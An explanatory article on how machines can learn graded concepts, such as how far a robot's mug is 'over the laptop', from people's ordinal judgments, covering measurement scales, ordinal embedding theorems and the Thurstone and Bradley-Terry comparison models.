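# Learning graded concepts from human ordinal judgments: what scaling theory can recover

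## Graded concepts, ordinal traces and kinds of scale

Learning a graded concept from ordinal judgments means teaching a machine how much of some property a situation has, using only people's judgments that one situation has more of it than another. Suppose a robot arm keeps carrying a mug of coffee over somebody's laptop, and the owner wants it to stop. She takes hold of the arm, places the mug directly above the laptop, and leads it outward until she is comfortable with the distance. Each position along the way is a little less "over the laptop" than the one before. She repeats this in a few directions and from a few heights, without ever giving the robot a number.

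Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) introduced this way of teaching in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. A *graded concept* is a property that a situation can have more or less of. Formally, it is a function φ from a description of the situation, its *state* s, to a number φ(s). For the robot, the state lists the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects around it. The number φ(s) is called the state's *latent value* because nobody observes it.

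The existence of a single number is already an assumption. The psychologist Louis Thurstone pointed out in *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928) that we readily say one person has more education than another even when their educations have little in common. This comparison implies a line on which both people can be placed, but the line may be purely conceptual.

A *trace* is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that a person orders from most to least of the concept, so that φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever sᵢ comes before sⱼ. Robotics papers call the concept a feature and the trace a feature trace. Because the inequality is not strict, φ may stay constant along part of a trace. One sweep of a robot arm, recorded at 100 positions, gives 4,950 ordered pairs, but the 99 pairs of neighbours imply all the rest.

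### Why ask for an order

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) rejected the alternative of asking a person for the value of each of many states and fitting a function to the answers. They argued that the robot would need a very large number of these labels and that people are unreliable at quantifying their preferences.

People can order items more accurately by comparing them directly than by giving each a number, even though two numbers also give an order. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments on an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned the 100 people in each experiment either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items, then turned the numbers into orderings and compared error rates. Comparison did better in all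 seven tasks. The gap was widest for distances between cities, where people who estimated distances put pairs in the wrong order 46% of the time, against 17% for people who picked the longer distance. The estimators also took longer, with a median of 305 seconds against 84. The gap was small for rating advertising taglines (31% against 29%), where there was no right answer and the figures measure disagreement. The researchers' explanation is that people do not compare two things by first scoring each.

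A comparison gives at most one bit of information, while a score out of 100 can give several, so scoring may be the better choice even when it is noisier. Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers and choosing comparison if its error is low enough.

In a more recent experiment, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings twice, once by scoring them from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between pairs. The experts' agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a range from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with pairs and 0.697 with scores. They made about twelve times as many pairwise judgments as ratings, but agreement was still higher with pairs when the researchers equalised the counts. The pairwise judgments gave only a ranking in arbitrary units, with no way to compare a landscape with a figure painting.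 To get a scale, the researchers had to use the ratings on which the experts agreed most.

Learning from traces involves a similar compromise, because it uses some information beyond the order. By default, the learning method assumes that every trace starts at the concept's highest value and ends at its lowest. Where that is false, the person can rate the two ends, from 0 to 10 in the 2021 version and as percentages in the 2022 version.

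### What the numbers on a scale mean

Suppose an official writes 1, 2 and 3 beside the first three runners in a race. Writing 10, 20 and 500 would lose no information, because the numbers show only the order of finish, not the margins. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) generalized this test, classifying scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing information. He proposed this after a British scientific committee had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone could measure a sensation.

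| Scale | Changes that leave its meaning intact | What the numbers establish | Example from a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Which value is greater | Finishing places |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Also the ratios of differences | Time of day at which each runner crosses the line |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also the ratios of values | Time each runner took |

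The change in the first row is a *monotone transformation*, which changes the values but keeps their order. It may widen some gaps between values and narrow others, as squaring a set of positive numbers does. Stevens used this as a quick check: if a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes all its values, it is not even an interval scale.

Temperature illustrates the other two rows. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit, so the conversion preserves comparisons of differences. It does not preserve ratios of values, since 60 and 30 °C become 140 and 86 °F. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, something at 60 °C is not twice as hot as something at 30 °C. On the Kelvin scale, where zero is not a convention,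 the two readings are about 333 and 303, so the first is about a tenth higher.

Survey answers from 1 to 7 are much more like finishing places in a race than like temperatures, because nothing guarantees that moving from 5 to 6 is the same increase in agreement as moving from 6 to 7. The physicist Norman Campbell denied that ordering things counts as measurement at all, while Stevens used the word for any consistent rule that assigns numbers. Their disagreement here was largely about the word, since neither thought that an order determines the size of the gaps.

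### Five states on one trace

An example trace has five states, A to E, with true values 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. In state A the mug is directly above the laptop, and the owner stops at state E. The learner receives the order A, B, C, D, E but not the values.

Squaring the values gives 1, 0.81, 0.36, 0.04 and 0. The order is the same, so nobody could tell from the trace that a learner had settled on the squares instead of the true values. But the two sets differ in ways that may matter to a robot. The steepest drop is between C and D (0.4) with the true values, and between B and C (0.45) with the squares.

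The true values and their squares can even lead to different choices of path. A common way to score a path is to add up the concept over the states along it. Suppose one path holds the mug for a second at B and a second at D, and another holds it for two seconds at C. The true totals are 1.1 and 1.2, so the first path is less "over the laptop". With squared values, the totals are 0.85 and 0.72, so the second path is less "over the laptop". Stevens warned of this in 1946. The median item stays the median under any monotone transformation, but a mean depends on the spacing between values, and so does a comparison of totals. Stevens also conceded that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores and often get useful results. This works when the gaps are nearly equal or the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

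A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it. To show that it isn't, one looks for two different values of the quantity that would produce exactly the same data. The order of the five states is identifiable from the trace. The size of the drop from C to D is not. If the owner never slips, she can repeat the trace a million times and the true values and their squares will fit equally well. (People do slip, and psychologists have found ways to use the slips, at the cost of an assumption about how they arise.)

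The assumptions belong in the definition because they help determine the values. Suppose the learner assumes that A has value 1, E has value 0, and the owner moved down in equal steps. Every value is then identifiable, as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Three of the five are wrong, and more traces through the same states would not reveal the error.

### Having more of a property and being better

The questions "Which of these has more of the property?" and "Which of these is better?" are easy to confuse when the property is a good one. The painting experts judged brush technique, among other things, and more accomplished brushwork is better brushwork. With the mug, the two questions have opposite answers because the owner wants less of the concept. With the strength of tea, neither answer determines the other, because most people like some middle strength best, which psychologists call an ideal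 point. Someone who prefers the second cup to the first may have found the first too weak or too strong.

Thurstone based a method of measuring opinion on the distinction between where a statement lies on a scale from extreme pacifism to extreme militarism and whether a given person endorses it. Pacifists and militarists should be able to place the statements equally well.

*The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* (Hinckley, 1932) tested whether people can do this. Students sorted 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans into eleven piles, from the lowest position to the highest. The scale values from white students with hostile views correlated at 0.98 with those from white students with favourable views, and the two groups put the 32 statements of the final scale in the same order, with one exception. The correlation between the hostile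 group and a group of Black students was 0.935.

This is good evidence that people can judge amount apart from what they favour, but the procedure makes it look somewhat stronger than it is. Hinckley discarded every judge who put 30 or more statements in one pile, assuming they had been careless, and noted that such bunching was especially common among the Black students. But a person with strong convictions might honestly see many statements as extreme. The rule would have removed that person, and with them some of the influence of convictions on judgments that the study was meant to detect.

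Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, ask a robot's user the two questions separately. They learn the concept by asking in which of two states the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the laptop. The *reward*, the number that the robot tries to maximise, is often a weighted sum of several concepts, and they learn it by asking which of two states the user prefers. With simulated users, this method needed only a tenth as many preference queries to match the accuracy of methods that learn everything from preferences. However, the phrase "better respects" still invites some evaluation. An empty mug near the laptop counts as respecting the distance better than a full one, so the answer already reflects how much the distance matters.

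Separating the concept from the reward makes the reward easier to learn. Bobu and colleagues note that a robot could conclude from one demonstration of a good path that the person likes the cup upright, or likes curved movements. If the robot already has the concept of distance from the laptop, it has much less to infer.

Traces don't fully separate the two questions either. The owner orders positions by how far over the laptop they are, which is a judgment of amount. But she stops when she feels comfortable, and the learning method by default treats her stopping point as the bottom of the scale. Two people with the same idea of "over the laptop" but different comfort levels would therefore teach the robot different zero points. In the 2021 experiments, the expert stopped at a chosen radius of 0.3 metres.

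### Where the methods come from

This subject combines psychological scaling with the newer work of learning reward features from people. Psychological scaling goes back to 1927, when Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* took attributes such as the excellence of handwriting and used the proportion of times people judge one specimen above another to space the specimens along a line. Thurstone called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct" and treated its zero and unit as arbitrary. Bobu and colleagues recount that by 2007 researchers were already inferring reward features from demonstrations of whole tasks. In 2020, the first version of the work on traces instead had people teach a feature directly. It borrowed from psychology the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that a person will judge one item above another. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal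 for Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the laptop example, including a version in which the arm has to avoid the laptop only when the cup it carries is open. The experiments compare each learned concept with a known true one, using measures that include Spearman correlation and mean squared error. Spearman correlation depends only on order, but mean squared error also penalises wrong spacing, so a learner could order every state correctly and still have a high mean squared error.

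## What orderings alone can identify

Suppose the laptop's owner compares every pair of states without error and reports when two states have the same amount of the concept. An ordering cannot contain more information than this, and it still fixes the latent values only up to a monotone transformation.

To see why, let f be any strictly increasing function. If φ(s) is greater than φ(t), then f(φ(s)) is greater than f(φ(t)), and if φ(s) equals φ(t), then f(φ(s)) equals f(φ(t)). So φ and f(φ) give the same answer to every question about which state has more. The converse also holds. If another function ψ fits all of the owner's answers, then states with equal φ have equal ψ, and states with larger φ have larger ψ, so ψ is a monotone transformation of φ.

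Adding more states doesn't reveal the spacing between latent values. A new state between C and D has a value between theirs, and any f will put it between f(C) and f(D). This holds for any number of new states, even every point on a continuous path. The owner does gain a finer ranking. She might learn that one position has more of the concept than 73% of the positions she recorded. But 0.73 can't be taken as its latent value, because the percentage would have been lower if she had recorded more positions close to the laptop. Percentiles match the latent values only if the recorded positions are evenly spread along the concept, and that is an assumption about the spacing she was trying to learn.

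A trace carries slightly less information than a complete ordering. Its inequalities are not strict, so a constant function satisfies all of them. Fixing the two ends of the trace at different values rules out constant functions.

### Which conclusions an order supports

A working rule follows. Order alone supports a conclusion only if every monotone transformation of the values preserves it.

This is a special case of a standard definition in measurement theory. Roberts, in a passage quoted in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, calls a statement about scales meaningful if every admissible transformation of those scales leaves its truth unchanged. He traces the definition to work by Suppes in 1959 and by Suppes and Zinnes in 1963. The reasoning, which *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) attributes to Stevens, is that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units of length,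 so a conclusion should not depend on which one is used.

"Meaningful" is a slightly misleading word here. If the concept has true values, then "the drop from C to D is the largest" is intelligible and either true or false, but the order alone doesn't determine which. Someone with other evidence about the spacing can still assert it.

The table applies the rule to five uses of a learned concept. Every row except the one on averages takes its states from the earlier trace, where A to E have true values 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The transformation is the square root.

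| Use | With the true values | With their square roots | Does order alone support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the states | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E | Yes |
| Picking the maximum of C, D and E | C | C | Yes |
| Finding the states with at least as much as C | A, B, C | A, B, C | Yes |
| Comparing the average of 0.1 and 0.9 with that of two values of 0.45 | 0.50 is more than 0.45 | 0.63 is less than 0.67 | No |
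| Comparing the drop from C to D with the drop from D to E | 0.4 is more than 0.2 | 0.33 is less than 0.45 | No |

The first three rows need an argument, because a single transformation can refute a conclusion but not establish it. Monotone transformations preserve the ranking by definition. They also preserve the maximum, because if nothing exceeded a state before the transformation, nothing exceeds it afterwards. A cut-off placed at state C is preserved because C's value is transformed along with all the others. But a cut-off set at a fixed number can select different states after a transformation. A robot that slows down whenever the concept exceeds 0.7 will slow down at A and B if it has learned the true values, and also at C if it has learned their square roots, since the square root of 0.6 is 0.77.

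The averages reverse because the square root raises 0.9 by only 0.05, while it raises 0.1 and each 0.45 by 0.22. Comparing average answers to a happiness survey presents the same difficulty.

Some comparisons of averages hold under any monotone transformation, though. Suppose two groups of equal size are each sorted from largest to smallest. If every value in the first group is at least as large as its counterpart in the second, as with 0.9 and 0.5 against 0.8 and 0.3, the first group's average will be at least as large after any such transformation. If each group is ahead at some position, as with 0.9 and 0.1 against 0.45 and 0.45, the transformation determines which average is higher. For example, a transformation could send everything below 0.3 almost to 0 and everything above it almost to 1. The average then nearly equals the share of values above 0.3, so the two values of 0.45 have the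 higher average. With the threshold at 0.7, the other pair does. So a robot that has learned only an order can determine which of two equally long paths is less "over the laptop" in total only when one path is lower all the way down the sorted list.

An ordering also determines which of two differences is larger when one contains the other. If A, B, C and D are ranked from highest to lowest, the drop from A to D is larger than the drop from B to C, whatever the spacing. When neither drop contains the other, the ordering doesn't determine which is larger. This matters for any reward that weighs one concept against another, because the trade-off depends on how much each concept changes.

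### Asking about gaps

The obvious remedy is to ask about the differences directly. Suppose a new trace has three states, A, B and C. Setting A to 1 and C to 0 fixes the scale's zero and unit, which are otherwise arbitrary. From the order, the learner can then infer only that B's value, b, lies between 0 and 1.

Now the owner judges that the gap from A to B is smaller than the gap from B to C, so 1 − b < b, and b lies between 0.5 and 1. This judgment excludes half the range and many of the monotone transformations that the order allowed. If b is 0.6, for instance, a learner can no longer square the values, because b would become 0.36 and the gap from A to B would be larger than the gap from B to C.

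Narrowing the range further requires more states. Suppose b is really 0.62. The owner finds a state between B and C and judges each of the two resulting steps to be smaller than the gap from A to B. The steps add up to b, and each is smaller than 1 − b, so b < 2(1 − b), which means b is below 2/3.

The same reasoning works with any number of steps. Suppose intermediate states divide the gap from A to B into q steps and the gap from B to C into p steps. If each of the p steps is larger than each of the q steps, their average is also larger, so b/p > (1 − b)/q, which gives b > p/(p + q). If each of the p steps is smaller, b < p/(p + q).

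| Steps from A to B (q) | Steps from B to C (p) | Judgment about the steps from B to C | What remains possible for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Larger | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Each is smaller | 0.5 to 0.667 |
| 2 | 3 | Each is larger | 0.6 to 0.667 |
| 3 | 5 | Each is smaller | 0.6 to 0.625 |

In principle this can continue without limit, but it gets harder. Even if the owner divides both gaps evenly, she has to see that steps of 0.124 are smaller than steps of 0.127 in the last row.

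The first judgment in the table, whether B is nearer to A or to C, is a *triple comparison* because it involves three states. Some later ones compare two gaps with no state in common, which makes them *quadruple comparisons*. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, concentrate on triples because people find them more natural. They note that deciding whether purple or green is closer to red is easier than deciding whether red and green are more alike than a cow and a fish.

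### How much all the gap judgments fix

*Ordinal embedding* is the problem of placing items as points in a space so that the distances between them agree with a set of such comparisons. For a single graded concept, the space is a line, and the distance between two states is the difference between their latent values. For overall similarity, such as between colours or cars, the space may have several dimensions.

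Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a whole arrangement of points leaves every comparison of distances unchanged. Comparisons can therefore identify the arrangement at best up to a combination of these changes, called a *similarity transformation*. With finitely many points, the positions are even less constrained, because each comparison is an inequality with some room to spare. Ellenberg and Jain point out that one can typically move all the points by a small enough amount without changing any answer.

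Researchers had conjectured since the 1960s that this further freedom shrinks as the number of points grows. *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and Luxburg, 2014) proved it for the case in which all quadruple comparisons are available. As *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) restates the result, it assumes that the points lie in a bounded, connected, open region of a suitable shape, such as a finite union of balls, and that the distance from any spot in the region to the nearest point shrinks to zero as points are added. Any arrangement that fits all the comparisons must then approach the true one, up to a similarity transformation. Arias-Castro also showed that triple comparisons are enough and relaxed the conditions on the region's shape.

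On a line, a similarity transformation can only shift the values, change their unit or reverse them. Gap judgments don't determine which end has more of the concept, but a single ordinary comparison is enough to settle it. Ordering and gap judgments together therefore identify the latent values up to zero point and unit, which gives an interval scale without anyone having to supply a number.

Ellenberg and Jain show how fast the error shrinks for states on a line. Suppose the states run from 0 to 1 and every point in that interval is within α of some state. They prove that if another arrangement agrees on all triple comparisons, a suitable similarity transformation brings each of its states to less than 2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2) from the original position. With 51 roughly evenly spaced states, α is about 0.01 and the bound is 0.16. With 501 states, the bound is 0.023.

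The proof works by repeated halving. The comparisons determine which of any three states is in the middle, so the second arrangement has the same order as the first, possibly reversed. We can flip it if necessary and line up the ends so that both arrangements run from 0 to 1. In the first arrangement, the first state above 0.5 is at most 2α above it, because no gap between neighbours is wider than that. This state is nearer to 1 than to 0, so it must also be above 0.5 in the second arrangement, and is therefore at most 2α too low there. The same argument applies within each half, each quarter and so on, and each round adds at most 2α to the error. After about log₂(1/α) rounds, the states chosen this way are roughly as close together as neighbouring states. Running the argument from the opposite end limits how far a state can be too high.

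The bound is nearly the best possible. To show this, Ellenberg and Jain used sets of whole numbers in which no number is exactly halfway between two others, although no gap is very large. When states are placed according to such a set, no comparison is close to a tie, so their positions can shift by almost α without changing any answer.

The requirement that the states fill the interval is essential. In Ellenberg and Jain's example, half of the points lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and the other half between 0.9 and 1.1. Moving the second cluster 1,000 units further away changes none of the triple or quadruple comparisons, because every gap between the clusters was already larger than every gap within one, and the gaps between clusters all grow by the same amount. They compare this to a list of words that is half colours and half animals. People can reliably say that red is more like blue than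 like bird, but not how many times further away bird is. Similarly, if an owner shows the robot only mug positions right above the laptop and positions on the far side of the room, the distance between the two groups remains undetermined, however many gaps she judges.

### More than one dimension

In several dimensions the known guarantees are weaker. They depend on ε, the largest distance from any spot in the region to the nearest point. Arias-Castro proved that the error is at most proportional to ε with all quadruple comparisons and to √ε with triples, for regions without sharp corners. With n points spread evenly in d dimensions, ε shrinks like n to the power −1/d. Halving the guaranteed error in three dimensions therefore takes 8 times as many points with quadruples and 64 times as many with triples.

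These guarantees may be very pessimistic. Ellenberg and Jain generated random sets of 10 to 45 points in one to five dimensions, computed all the triple comparisons, and used an algorithm to reconstruct the points from them. The largest error fell at least as fast as the inverse square of the number of points, and the rate did not seem to depend on the dimension. They call this very modest evidence, since the algorithm may have missed arrangements that fit the comparisons but lie far from the original points.

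Extra dimensions help when the items form clusters. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*, showed that the points need not fill a connected region, as long as they fill some small ball. The rest can lie anywhere. Once the comparisons have fixed the points in the ball, they determine the position of any other item. Comparing the item's distances to points within the ball gives the direction in which it lies, and the directions from two different parts of the ball cross at a single spot, just as a surveyor locates a distant tower by taking its bearing from two places.

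The paper states this theorem without restricting the dimension, but the proof picks two smaller balls that are not in line with the item, and on a line there are none. Ellenberg and Jain's two clusters are a counterexample there. So the relaxed condition is no use for a single graded concept, which still needs states all along its range. (The paper has similar results for rankings by people who each prefer the items closest to their own ideal point.)

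### Similar questions with different yields

The wording of a question about three items can determine whether the answers contain any information about spacing. Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2016), in *Lens Depth Function and k-Relative Neighborhood Graph*, studied the question "Which of these three is the most central?", meaning the one that best represents all three. In their example of a sports car, a fire truck and an off-road vehicle, the natural answer is the off-road vehicle. They collected 7,097 such answers about pictures of 60 cars, with a median response time of about four seconds.

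On a line, the most central of three items is always the middle one, wherever it lies between the other two. Monotone transformations of the positions therefore don't change any answers about which item is most central, so even a complete set of these answers recovers only the ranking, up to reversal. Kleindessner and von Luxburg note that triple comparisons of distance, by contrast, recover the positions.

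The similar question "Which is the odd one out?" does measure gaps when the states lie on a line. The odd one out is the end state further from the middle one, so the answer shows which of the two gaps is larger. Someone who wants to learn the spacing of a concept from questions about three states should use this wording rather than the other.

In two or more dimensions, asking which item is most central may identify the arrangement as well as the other questions do. Kleindessner and von Luxburg gave an algorithm all the correct answers to this question for 100 points in a plane, and it recovered the arrangement almost perfectly. They saw the same result with many other arrangements and conjectured that it holds in general.

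### Circles and spheres

Some properties, such as hue and compass direction, run in a circle rather than along a line. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, extended the theory to points on a sphere of radius 1. They proved that all the triple comparisons determine the points in the limit, up to rotation and reflection, as long as the points fill some patch of the sphere and the solution does not collapse them all into one. Because the radius is given, the unit of distance is fixed too.

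Points on a circle must cover more of it than points on a sphere. They have to fill an open arc that contains a closed half of the circle. Coda and Arias-Castro give a counterexample in which the points fill exactly half the circle. Halving all their angles squeezes them into a quarter of the circle and preserves every triple comparison. An arc can be stretched or compressed evenly in this way, whereas a patch of a sphere cannot change size without distortion. With hues from red to green only, a learner could recover their relative spacing but not how much of the colour circle they cover.

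### The number of comparisons and the effect of errors

The basic theorems assume somebody has answered every comparison. For 100 states, that means 485,100 triple comparisons or more than 12 million quadruple ones, whereas comparing only neighbours along a trace takes 99. Most of the answers are redundant. Arias-Castro showed that comparing each item's distances to a small set of landmark items is enough, provided the landmarks gradually fill the region. The number of comparisons then grows only slightly faster than the number of items. In *Revealing the Basis*, Anderton, Pavlu and Aslam (2018) select on the order of nd log n comparisons for n items in d dimensions. If an algorithm satisfies all of them, the result is almost perfect for sufficiently dense data.

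The assumption that every answer is correct is harder to give up. Judgments between nearly equal gaps narrow a range most, but people are also most likely to get them wrong. A single wrong answer in the last row of the table on gaps could exclude the true value of b. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (2016) gives error bounds for a limited number of items and answers, but it assumes a known observation model, a rule that connects the distances to the answers people give. With such a rule, even inconsistent answers about which state has more can reveal something about spacing.

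## Turning noisy comparisons into a scale with the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

People make more mistakes when the things they compare are close. Suppose the laptop's owner compares the same mug positions many times over several weeks. She judges A to be more "over the laptop" than B in 95 comparisons out of 100, and B more than C in only 55. The gap from A to B is then presumably larger than the gap from B to C, which we couldn't infer from her comparisons if she never made mistakes.

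This inference assumes that an item's *win rate* against another, the share of comparisons in which people judge it to have more, depends only on the difference in their latent values and rises with that difference. Estimating how much larger the first gap is also requires assuming a *link function*, a specific curve that maps differences in latent value to probabilities. The first gap is 13 times the second with the Thurstone model's curve and 15 times with the Bradley-Terry model's.

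### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times does not always pick the same one. Thurstone inferred from this that the perceived quality of a specimen fluctuates. In his model, the perceived value of item 1 is normally distributed with mean φ₁, the item's latent value, and standard deviation σ₁, and likewise for item 2. In each comparison, the person picks the item with the higher perceived value.

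Item 1 therefore wins whenever its perceived value minus that of item 2 is positive. This difference is also normally distributed. Its mean is φ₁ − φ₂ and its variance is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂, where r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. So

P(1 beats 2) = F( (φ₁ − φ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) ),

where F(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. To go from win rates to gaps, one looks up x₁₂, the number at which F equals the observed win rate, and rearranges:

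φ₁ − φ₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Under the law of comparative judgment, a win rate of 0.5 gives x₁₂ = 0, meaning no gap, and a win rate of 0.75 gives x₁₂ = 0.67.

The law can't be solved in its full form, because each new pair of items adds an unknown correlation along with its win rate. Thurstone's smallest simplification was to assume the same correlation, r, for every pair. One item's mean can serve as the scale's zero and its standard deviation as the unit, which leaves 2n − 1 unknowns for n items. There are n(n − 1)/2 win rates, so the calculation needs at least five items.

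Thurstone then considered two influences on the correlation r. A judge in a generous mood sees more quality in both specimens, which makes r positive. Contrast has the opposite effect, since an unusually fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse. He expected contrast to be slight for complicated things like handwriting and strong for simple ones like shades of grey, and he thought zero was a safe value of r for the complicated ones.

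The simplest version, which he called Case V, also assumes that every item has the same standard deviation σ. The square root becomes √2 σ, and with σ as the unit of measurement the law reduces to

φ₁ − φ₂ = 1.414 x₁₂.

For the owner's comparisons, this puts A 2.33 units above B and B 0.18 units above C. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling. He expected more from Case IV, which lets the standard deviations differ a little.

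*Equally Often Noticed Differences*, a companion article from the same year, illustrates his reason with three imagined handwriting specimens, A, B and C, of increasing quality. Judges agree closely about A, less about B and least about C, so each specimen's standard deviation is 1.5 times the previous one's. B lies one of A's standard deviations above A, and C lies one of B's standard deviations above B, so the gap from B to C is 1.5 times the gap from A to B. But both comparisons have a win rate of 0.71, because the noise grows in proportion to the gap, and Case V would therefore give equal gaps. Thurstone thought equal noise was a fair assumption for weights that look alike and have the same temperature, but hardly likely for English compositions. The assumption may also fail for mug positions, if the owner judges positions near the laptop's edge much more precisely than distant ones.

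### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength γ and makes the chance of winning proportional to it:

P(1 beats 2) = γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂).

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Taking the latent value to be the logarithm of the strength, φ = ln γ, gives an equivalent formula that depends only on a difference:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(φ₁ − φ₂)).

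The odds of a win are then e^(φ₁ − φ₂), so the difference in latent value is the logarithm of the odds. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Zermelo in 1929, who called the γ's playing strengths, and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. The formula is now used to rank tennis players and language models, and researchers use its likelihood to train neural networks on human comparisons.

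Thurstone's Case V and Bradley-Terry are the same model with different noise. Bradley-Terry also follows from fluctuating perceived values if the fluctuations are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve used to model the largest of many random values. The difference between two such fluctuations has a logistic distribution, which looks like the normal distribution in Case V but with somewhat heavier tails.

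Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.75. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds are 3 to 1 for each pair. Adding differences means multiplying odds, so A beats C with odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. In the Thurstone model, the two values of x add up to 1.35, so A beats C with probability F(1.35), or 0.91. Even if the two probabilities of 0.75 were known exactly, it would take about 2,800 direct comparisons of A with C for the difference between these predictions to reach twice its standard error.

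### How spacing depends on the link

Two models can match on nearly every win rate and still produce different spacing. The table shows the gap that each win rate implies, as a multiple of the gap for a win rate of 0.75.

| Win rate | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone, Case V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.999 | 6.3 | 4.6 |

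The choice between the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models hardly matters for win rates up to about 0.90. At 0.99, the Bradley-Terry gap is over a fifth larger than the Thurstone gap. Less conventional curves differ much more. If the win rate rose in a straight line with the gap until it reached 1, a win rate of 0.99 would mean a gap only twice as large as a win rate of 0.75 would. With very heavy-tailed Cauchy noise, the gap at 0.99 would be 32 times the gap at 0.75.

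Thurstone denied that normality was an assumption, since he defined the scale as the spacing of items that makes each item's fluctuations normal. This definition is less circular than it sounds, because the same spacing must also make the fluctuations of neighbouring items normal. He believed that only one shape of distribution could meet this requirement, but he had not shown which. He wrote that showing this would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement. He used the normal curve because it fit the data closely, but the table suggests that the logistic curve would have fit almost as well.

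Intermediate items make the test much better at distinguishing the models. Suppose the owner finds a chain of five positions in which each beats the next with probability 0.75, and then compares the first with the last. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds are 81 to 1 in favor of the first, so the last should win about 12 comparisons in 1,000. Under the Thurstone model, it should win 3 or 4. With a straight-line link, it should never win.

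The chain also reduces the need to assume a particular link function. If noise is the same everywhere, the four steps are equal in size under any link function because they have the same win rate. More generally, a higher win rate means a larger gap under every increasing link function, so win rates provide the comparisons of gaps that ordinal embedding uses to recover an interval scale. Researchers with many closely spaced states can therefore estimate the spacing without choosing between Thurstone and Bradley-Terry, but with three widely spaced states, their estimate depends on that choice.

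### What the win rates fix

For a given link function, unlimited comparisons identify every difference in latent value but not the zero point, because adding 5 to all the values leaves the differences unchanged. Researchers usually fix the zero point by making the values sum to zero or by setting one item's value to zero.

The scale's unit depends on the amount of noise in the judgments. If the owner becomes more careful and her judgments fluctuate half as much, every gap on the scale doubles, even though the concept hasn't changed. In the Bradley-Terry model, an item that won 75% of its comparisons with another item would then win 90%. Scales from two sets of comparisons may therefore have different units, which matters especially when some people's judgments are noisier than others'.

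Two differences that are equal in units of noise may be unequal in the quantity somebody wanted to measure. The smallest change in weight that people notice is roughly proportional to the weight, so they might tell 1 kg from 1.2 kg about as often as 30 kg from 36 kg. A scale built from their comparisons would make these gaps equal, although one is 0.2 kg and the other is 6 kg. Because the comparisons measure how easily people can tell the weights apart, more data would make the scale more precise without bringing it closer to kilograms. The same problem arises if a robot needs a scale for "over the laptop" in units of distance.

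Even within the Bradley-Terry model, whether gaps are equal depends on whether items are described by their strengths or by the logarithms of those strengths, the latent values. The three items with successive win rates of 0.75 have strengths of 9, 3 and 1, and latent values of 2.2, 1.1 and 0. Only the latent values are evenly spaced, though both forms give the same probabilities. The reason to prefer the latent values is the assumption that judgments reflect a latent value plus noise, which the win rates don't establish.

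### When a finite estimate exists

Real win rates come from a limited number of comparisons, and some pairs may have none. Researchers usually estimate the latent values by *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the values that make the observed judgments most probable. Sometimes no finite values do this. For example, if A has won every comparison, raising its value always makes the judgments more probable, so its estimate goes to infinity.

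Fang and colleagues give the necessary and sufficient condition, which Ford proved in 1957, for the Bradley-Terry model to have a finite and unique estimate once the zero of the scale is set. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, we must be able to follow arrows from any item to any other.

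A flawless trace violates this condition. Its arrows run from A to B, C, D and E, and none runs back, so widening all the gaps always makes the observed order more probable. A single slip can be enough to fix this. If the owner once judges E to have more than A, that arrow closes the loop and all five values become finite. If her only slip is to judge B above A, the gap between those two becomes finite, but the gaps between them and the other three states stay infinite.

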